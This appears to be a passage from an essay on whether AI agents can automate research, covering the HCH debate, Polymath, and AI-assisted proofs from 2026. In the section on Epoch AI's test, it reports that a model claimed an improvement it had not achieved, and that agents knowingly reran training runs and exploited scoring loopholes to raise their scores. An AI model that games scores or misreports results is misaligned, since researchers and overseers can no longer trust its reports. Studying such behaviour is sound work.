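The planner in these runs stayed for the whole project, so replacing it cannot explain the results, and remembering the project did not make it replan well. A software fault forced one agent to restart from its files 14 times and the other five times, and Kirgis and colleagues saw no difference in quality that they could attribute to the restarts. This is weak evidence, because there were only two runs and both failed, but it suggests that something other than forgetting was holding the agents back.

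The study covers only two questions, the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and the agents had to submit a paper, which may have pushed them towards a negative result. Some of the researchers are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, as they point out. The researchers disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or had stuck to an early conclusion. A repeat of the drift question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software reproduced most of the failures, though that agent ran out of money after two days, while the original agents had left money unspent.

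*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a problem with a clearer score. Epoch AI asked two models to invent a technique for the later stages of training a language model, with 3,000 hours of GPU time each. It compared their techniques with a recent human method that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own mistakes. After Epoch AI adjusted for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance, although the model reported an improvement. Kirgis and colleagues note that Anthropic deliberately limits Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which may explain part of its poor result.

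Both models got stuck and then quietly switched to an easier goal. They repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance, and their working notes showed that they knew they were doing this. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) found a similar pattern in 252 solutions to long AI research tasks. Sixteen exploited loopholes in the scoring, and only three contained a new approach. Those three looked at the task differently rather than using new techniques.

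Newer models that had probably read about the human method in training did better, but still did not match it. One of them, Claude Fable 5.1, tried to build the method and abandoned it after several negative experiments. It had the right idea but gave it up too soon, so more ideas would not have helped in this case. Epoch AI's test covers a single invention, and the company expects to repeat the test. Its staff also tried the models of November 2026 on their own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard the staff would expect of an employee.

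### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

Agents can do much of the remaining work if a human stays in charge of the research question. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how the company's researchers use coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports what shares of the delegated tasks the agents completed without human help.

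| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded without help on 79% of the jobs that involved watching a training run for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. METR's horizon of about 12 hours for a model from early 2026 would suggest higher success rates, but researchers' requests, unlike METR's tasks, usually leave out a lot of detail. Part of the gap may also come from researchers stepping in when an agent could have finished alone.

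This arrangement resembles the one in which only the planner remembers earlier work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* describes the agents as carrying out bounded pieces of work while people decide what needs doing. The planner here is a person who has worked on the question for months. The arrangement works well enough that OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily every day.

AI companies report handing over some of the planning too. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later training of a smaller model, Luna, from a rather vague prompt, and that Anthropic says humans make less than 10% of the decisions about direction. But training a smaller model has a fairly stable goal, even if the prompt is vague, and a percentage of decisions doesn't show how important each one was. In the BigTrak experiment, a student might make dozens of choices about which program to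 try next, but the one that solved the problem was to stop treating the number as a count.

OpenAI acknowledges that its researchers may have changed what they delegated between March and October, which is another flaw in its comparison of the two months. People who use agents every day learn which pieces of work the agents finish and split their projects accordingly, so the success rate could rise because the researchers became better at splitting the work, even if the agents had not improved.

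## Whether many short-lived thinkers can produce a new idea

A new idea usually arrives in a moment, but a worker with a short stint may lack the preparation it depends on. Andrew Wiles saw how to repair his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a single morning in September 1994, after years of work on the theorem. Another mathematician given all of Wiles's notes that morning might have had the same idea, or might have needed years to be ready for it. AI safety researchers disagree about such cases, and have argued about them mostly through a thought experiment by Christiano.

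### A person who can consult copies of themselves

Christiano (2018), in *Humans Consulting HCH*, imagines a man called Hugh who has a machine that answers questions. The machine answers exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without limit, while each copy thinks only briefly. The name HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", so the abbreviation contains itself. If *H*(*q*, *M*) is Hugh's answer to question *q* when he has machine *M*, then

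HCH(*q*) = *H*(*q*, HCH).

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* treats HCH as a tree of questions with no limit on the number of workers. A relay of three workers would instead be

*H*(*x*, 0, *H*(*x*, 1, *H*(*x*, 2, start))),

where each worker receives the problem *x*, the number of turns left and the previous worker's notes.

HCH finishes if each copy of Hugh asks only simpler questions than the one it received. If Hugh always passes the question on unchanged, no copy does any work. In one commenter's example, Hugh can't prove a mathematical conjecture, but he could if he had lemmas A, B and C, so he asks for a proof of each. The copy working on A asks for three smaller lemmas, one of which is easy enough to prove directly. Copies may prove the same lemma thousands of times, because those in different branches of the tree cannot see each other's work.

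Another commenter asked what the tree could do with ten levels if each person had one day and could ask ten questions. Christiano guessed that this was roughly enough to go from no calculus to general relativity, if short messages could point to longer ones. He added that most people were less optimistic. The commenter replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus.

Such a tree contains

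(10¹⁰ − 1) / (10 − 1) = 1,111,111,111

people, whose days add up to about 4.4 million working years. Einstein took about eight years to get from his first idea for general relativity to the finished theory, so the tree would use several hundred thousand times the labour, against Greenblatt's cap of 100. Christiano doesn't intend anyone to run the whole tree, since iterated amplification needs only a few copies at a time.

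### The argument that any train of thought can be divided

Someone who works on a problem for a year never has the whole year's work in mind. Each day they have their notes, what they remember and a few hours to think. If they could write down what they remember, a different person could do each day's thinking.

Christiano's own version doesn't require anyone to repeat a particular thinker's steps. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2018 critique of Christiano's proposal doubted that short-lived workers could do a year of first-rate scientific thinking. Christiano answered that the method divides the problem rather than the year, so different people can consider different approaches, check one approach against separate constraints, or compare a hypothesis with separate observations. He also argued that people can share anything they can formalise, and that intuition is only a faster way to reach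 what formal rules would also reach.

A simple example supports him. A farmer has 100 metres of fence and wants the largest rectangular pen. If one side is *x* metres, the other is 50 − *x*, and the area is 50*x* − *x*². A worker who knows algebra but no calculus gets a card that says to replace 50*x* with 50 and *x*² with 2*x*, then find the *x* that makes the result zero. The worker gets 50 − 2*x* = 0, so *x* is 25 and the best pen is a square. The worker has used a derivative without knowing what one is, but whoever wrote the card had to know.

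Many short-lived workers could certainly produce a new idea if the work were split finely enough, because a person with pencil, paper and a list of rules can carry out any computation. Enough people could simulate a scientist's whole brain, each doing a few sums. People in this debate call such workers "human transistors". They would be no use for safety, because Christiano wants workers who understand their own part and would refuse to do something harmful, and a worker who adds two numbers inside a simulated brain can't tell what that brain is planning. The dispute is therefore about whether short-lived workers can produce new ideas while still understanding what they are doing.

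### Fields that take longer than a day to learn

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, argues in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (Yudkowsky, 2018) that many short-lived thinkers can't produce a new idea. The text includes Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky imagines copies of a clever person, each of which starts out knowing only arithmetic, could learn algebra by the evening, and disappears after one day. He asks how such copies could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that uses second derivatives.

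He chose this method because he thinks no everyday comparison explains it well enough for an engineer to use. Comparing a second derivative to acceleration doesn't get anyone as far as the method, and a person without calculus would be unlikely to think of a better comparison. Learning calculus changes which ideas a person can have next, but in the tree that change is lost every evening.

Christiano replied that they disagreed about how far thinking can be divided, and that experiments could settle it. He thought there was a good chance that people with moderate training could split a task like this one into tiny pieces without becoming human transistors, and he hoped for good demonstrations within one or two years. Two years later, he told a reader that work on easier questions was making reasonable progress, but much more slowly than he had hoped.

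At least one sceptic's view depended heavily on how long each scientist would work. When Christiano asked whether 100,000 scientists working for a week each, one after another, could match one scientist working for a year, the sceptic thought they probably could, because each might learn the essentials in a day or two and have the rest of the week to add something. But the sceptic doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist's week. Even the first arrangement uses about 1,900 times as much labour as one scientist working for a year, so it may be impractical even if it would work.

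Another commenter thought that a week might be too short for the most interesting problems, because a scientist could spend all of it absorbing what others had done and then leave. Christiano answered that nobody has to absorb everything. If a theory has to satisfy conditions A and B, one person can understand A and another can understand B. He asked for an example of scientific understanding that people could not divide this way.

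His answer works better for judging theories than for finding them. Suppose one candidate theory in a thousand satisfies A, one in a thousand satisfies B, and the two are unrelated. Somebody who understands neither condition has to propose about a million candidates to find one that satisfies both. Somebody who understands only A can limit the proposals to candidates that satisfy it, and needs about a thousand. Somebody who understands both may need only a few. Splitting the conditions among workers keeps the checking easy but can make the search a thousand times longer. The longer search is affordable if each proposal costs a fraction of a cent, but not if each one takes a day to work out.

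### Abilities that people cannot explain

Wei Dai, a computer scientist and frequent critic of Christiano's proposal, pointed to abilities that people have but cannot describe. A skilled translator, for instance, has learned from years of examples and can use that knowledge only by reading a sentence and translating it. Workers who each translate a few words cannot use what the translator knows about whole sentences.

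Christiano conceded this in *Universality and security amplification*. He proposed to go on dividing tasks anyway and accept worse translations, even if the copies eventually knew no French and could only look words up in a dictionary. He hoped that a large enough group could recover the ability from outside sources, such as collections of translated texts.

Wei Dai thought dividing the work runs into the same difficulty. Splitting a request requires understanding what it means and what the person wants, which people do partly by intuition. Suppose a user asks for friendlier error messages from the compiler. A worker who sees only the request may make the wording more polite, when the user wanted to know which line to fix. Splitting the job of interpreting requests among other workers would probably make the interpretations even more literal. In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano listed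 obstacles that might make his approach fail, including that some important parts of thinking may be too big to learn safely and impossible to divide.

The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan is a harder case, because he produced new mathematics. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* describes a puzzle that a friend read to him. The houses on a street are numbered from 1 to *n*, where *n* is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of house *x* add up to the same total as those to its right. The puzzle asks for *n* and *x*.

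Short-horizon workers could solve this puzzle easily. The two sums are equal when *x*² = *n*(*n* + 1)/2, so a coordinator can give each of 451 workers one value of *n* and have them check whether *n*(*n* + 1)/2 is a perfect square. Only *n* = 288 works, which gives *x* = 204. But Ramanujan immediately gave a continued fraction, an endless chain of fractions within fractions, that covers every street length that has a solution. Workers given a wider range of lengths would find solutions at 1, 8, 49, 288 and 1,681 houses, but none of them would be assigned to work out what those numbers have in common.

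Christiano replied that a group can imitate flashes of insight by trying a huge number of proposals and judging each one. This turns the problem of having a good idea into the problem of recognising one. He also warned that a big enough search may find a bad proposal that fools the judge.

### Whether companies are a fair comparison

John Wentworth, another AI alignment researcher, thinks experience from ordinary work has already settled most of the question. He gives the example of a business owner and a lawyer who write a contract together. The owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law, but an owner who also knew the law would usually write a better contract. For centuries, companies have had strong reasons to solve this problem, but they still haven't.

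Wentworth also expects a large tree to favour persuasive answers over correct ones, even if everyone in it is honest. The tree with ten levels has a billion people at the bottom. If one in a million of them gives an answer that is wrong but alarming, such as a warning that seems urgent for the person at the top, there will be a thousand such answers. Eight people must pass each one up for it to reach the top. If each person relays an alarming answer half the time, about four of the thousand will get there. If each relays a dull wrong answer only a tenth of the time, the chance that even one of a thousand gets there is about 1 in 100,000.

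Wei Dai, himself a sceptic about HCH, objected that much of the waste in companies comes from people pursuing their own interests, a problem that copies of one person would not have. Wentworth answered that coordination had been difficult even at the start-ups of about 20 people where he had worked, though hardly anyone there tried to take undue credit. He was more receptive to another reply, that a company has to teach its procedures to every employee, while a tree made of copies of one AI model could use much better procedures because the model would have to be taught them only once.

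Companies are weaker evidence about new ideas than about contracts, since few of them try to get ideas from people who stay for only a day. The best evidence comes from mathematics, and Wentworth also said he was much more hopeful about splitting up work in mathematics than work that involves the real world.

### A theorem proved in blog comments

In January 2009 the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether a large group could solve a research problem in public. He wrote that ideally nobody would have to think very hard, and in his rules for the Polymath project he told people to post small ideas as they had them instead of going away for weeks and returning with something polished.

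Gowers chose the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which concerns strings of symbols such as 1, 2 and 3. Replacing both stars in a template like 1\*3\* with the same digit gives three strings, 1131, 1232 and 1333. According to the theorem, if the strings are long enough, any collection containing a fixed share of them, even one in a thousand, must include all three strings from some template. Hillel Furstenberg and Yitzhak Katznelson had proved this in 1991 with difficult methods from another field, and Gowers wanted an elementary proof.

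After 37 days, Gowers announced that the group had probably found a proof. Gowers and Michael Nielsen (2009) report in *Massively collaborative mathematics* that 27 people wrote about 800 substantive comments, or 170,000 words. The average contributor wrote about 30 comments of some 200 words each. The proof was new and covered the general theorem, though Gowers had started with a special case.

Short contributions clearly can add up to a new proof. But most of the active contributors followed the discussion for weeks, and a small core that included Gowers and Terence Tao wrote much of it. Each could remember which approaches had failed and why, so several people had the whole project in mind at once. Gowers and Nielsen found that people who arrived late struggled to see where they could help and worried about repeating something. Reading all the comments would take more than eleven hours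 at an ordinary reading speed, and mathematics takes much longer to read.

In a later Polymath project, improving a result was easier to share than making a breakthrough. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, who had worked mostly alone for years, proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by less than 70 million. Polymath participants lowered that figure to 4,680 within months. James Maynard, working alone, then found a different method that reduced it to 600, and the group combined the approaches to reach 246. The group made progress quickly because anyone could see whether a suggestion lowered the number. Other Polymath projects, with no such number to improve, faded out.

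### A wheel that improved without anyone understanding it

The wheel experiment in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) is closer to a chain of short-horizon workers. Each participant in a chain of five had five attempts to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by sliding a weight along each of its four spokes. That person then left, and the next received the last two settings and their speeds.

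The wheels' average speed rose along the chain from about 124 metres an hour to about 146. The best possible speed was about 154. After their attempts, participants had to predict which of two wheels would be faster. The last people in the chains did no better than the first, so they had inherited a good wheel without learning why it was good.

The wheel goes faster when its weights are near the hub, which makes it easier to set spinning, and when its balance is off-centre, which gives it a push at the start. In a second set of chains, each person could also pass on a written theory. The theories did not make the wheels faster or improve understanding overall. People who inherited a theory about one of the two effects understood that effect better and the other less, and they tried a narrower range of settings. A confident note from a predecessor can therefore do harm if it is incomplete,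 even when it is true.

Naur thought that a program dies when nobody has its theory, but the wheel experiment shows that a design can keep improving when nobody has a theory of it. The wheel had only four weights, though, each attempt took moments, and everybody could tell from the speed whether they had improved it. The people in the chain also didn't have to come up with the idea of the wheel.

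Given enough time, people who pass a method down through generations seem to produce something like invention. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how the Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon prepare bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. They scrape, grate and wash it, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for two more days before baking them. People who follow the method don't need to know what each step removes. But no one had to develop it by a deadline, and each person who passed it on had a lifetime to learn it.

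### What an AI worker knows before it starts

Yudkowsky's one-day person starts out knowing arithmetic, while a copy of a 2026 language model starts out knowing calculus, Hessian-free optimisation and most of the published literature. The model learned these in training, so every copy has the knowledge from the start, however briefly it runs. The objection that learning a field takes longer than a stint is therefore much weaker for AI, as long as the field already exists.

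Trained knowledge doesn't include anything the project has discovered since training. Suppose a series of workers is designing the compiler's intermediate representation, and on the tenth day one of them invents a new way of recording which values a loop can change. Every later copy knows how compilers generally work, but can learn about the invention only from the notes. If the notes explain it well, a later copy can learn it in minutes. But if the invention is like the lidar designer's private concepts, it may be missing from the notes.

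Christiano's scheme could turn one kind of knowledge into the other, because each round of training puts the group's results into the next model, whose copies then start with them. In principle this meets Yudkowsky's objection, since later copies keep what earlier ones learned in a day. But the long learning process then still exists, spread across successive models instead of taking place in one worker. The scheme also helps only with results that appear in the training data, and a project can't retrain its workers every night at a reasonable cost.

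Copies of a model can also be excellent checkers without being inventive, because checking a proof mostly requires knowing the field, which every copy learned in training. A 2026 study of 936 AI agents from 35 laboratories found that they checked work reliably but had few new ideas. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had reasonable initial ideas but responded badly to results, so a shortage of ideas may not be the only problem.

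### The open problems that fell in 2026

AI systems have nevertheless solved famous open problems, some of them with new ideas. But a finished proof doesn't show whether one long run found the key idea or many short-lived workers built it up from shared notes.

The smallest of these results would suit short-lived workers well. The Jacobian conjecture held that a function built from polynomials can be reversed if it stretches or shrinks volumes by the same factor everywhere. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample in three dimensions. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* counts it among the recent breakthroughs made by language models. The function fits in one social media post. It multiplies volumes by 2 everywhere (and flips them), but it sends several points to the same place, so it can't be reversed. Other mathematicians quickly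 confirmed this. As with Simon's faulty safe, anyone who found the answer could recognise it, so many people could have searched without talking to each other.

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture required a proof, not an example. It concerns low-degree polynomials that take many yes-or-no inputs and have values between 0 and 1. Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that if such a polynomial varies by a reasonable amount, at least one input must have a noticeable influence on it. The condition about variation excludes functions like the average of 10,000 coin flips, which is almost always close to one half and which no single flip affects much. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had shown that the conjecture would rule out an exponential quantum advantage on most random inputs for yes-or-no questions.

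*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), from Physical Superintelligence (PSI), credits a research system that the company built around instances of a non-public Anthropic model. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026) describes the instances analysing earlier results, proposing approaches and checking intermediate arguments. The system had a complete proof on the third day and then improved it twice. More than one instance took part, but one of them may have had the key idea during a long run while the others checked. The problem suited newcomers because it can be stated in a sentence and the model had probably read most of what people had written about it.

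OpenAI's disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which Gil Kalai reported in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False...* (2026), raises the same question. The conjecture held that a fairly short path of edges joins any two corners of a many-sided shape in many dimensions. The computer-checked disproof shows that some shapes need much longer paths, but not whether one agent found the construction or a group worked it out in stages, so it isn't yet evidence for either side.

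OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is the clearest case of a new concept. The conjecture implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the first reactions of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for much of her career. She found that the proof replaced the standard codes with "a completely new bizarre code" built by a strange recursive construction. A code here is a way of writing information down so that a quick test can detect a fake. No agent could have learned this code in training. If several agents built the proof, the later ones had to learn the code from the earlier ones, so at least one difficult new concept would have survived a handoff. If one long run produced the whole proof, it is no evidence that short-lived agents can produce new ideas.

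### The Riemann hypothesis

The best documented of these cases involves the Riemann hypothesis, and a person had a large part in it. The hypothesis, from 1859, limits how far the count of prime numbers can stray from a known estimate. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had tried and failed to resolve it on request, but had produced a new result about the related zeta function as a by-product. Two mathematicians examined that result, including Alpöge, who works for Anthropic.

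On November 20, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he said he found "working with Claude" (Harrison Dupré, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, 2026). According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge, who had been drawn to the problem since he was a student, guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting towards one where two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

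By this account, one person kept the aim in mind throughout and chose the setting, while the model supplied an essential piece. The idea therefore came from neither a single AI run nor a group of short-lived workers. In this arrangement only the planner has to remember, and the planner had been thinking about the problem for years. The late suggestion may have come from a session that had followed the argument for days or from a fresh one that had read a summary. Only the second case would show that a newcomer can supply a decisive idea.

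The comparison with August suggests that a mathematician's steering helped, since Claude failed when asked to settle the hypothesis and succeeded when a mathematician was steering. But the models may have differed between the two attempts, and Alpöge may have learned something from the first. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) quotes the mathematician Steven Strogatz, who called the pair "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse".

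Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a rival proof without AI, in a 940-page manuscript that by Masullo's own account was far from ready. Even if it turns out to be correct, one person's long effort was slower here than a person and an AI working together.

Alpöge's proof has about 17 million lines of Lean. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof checkers. Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers reached more than 250,000 pages, and Romero quotes him calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop". A new worker can therefore rely on the theorem at once, but can't easily learn the ideas behind it and use them on another problem, though Tao noted that there is at least a human author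 to ask.
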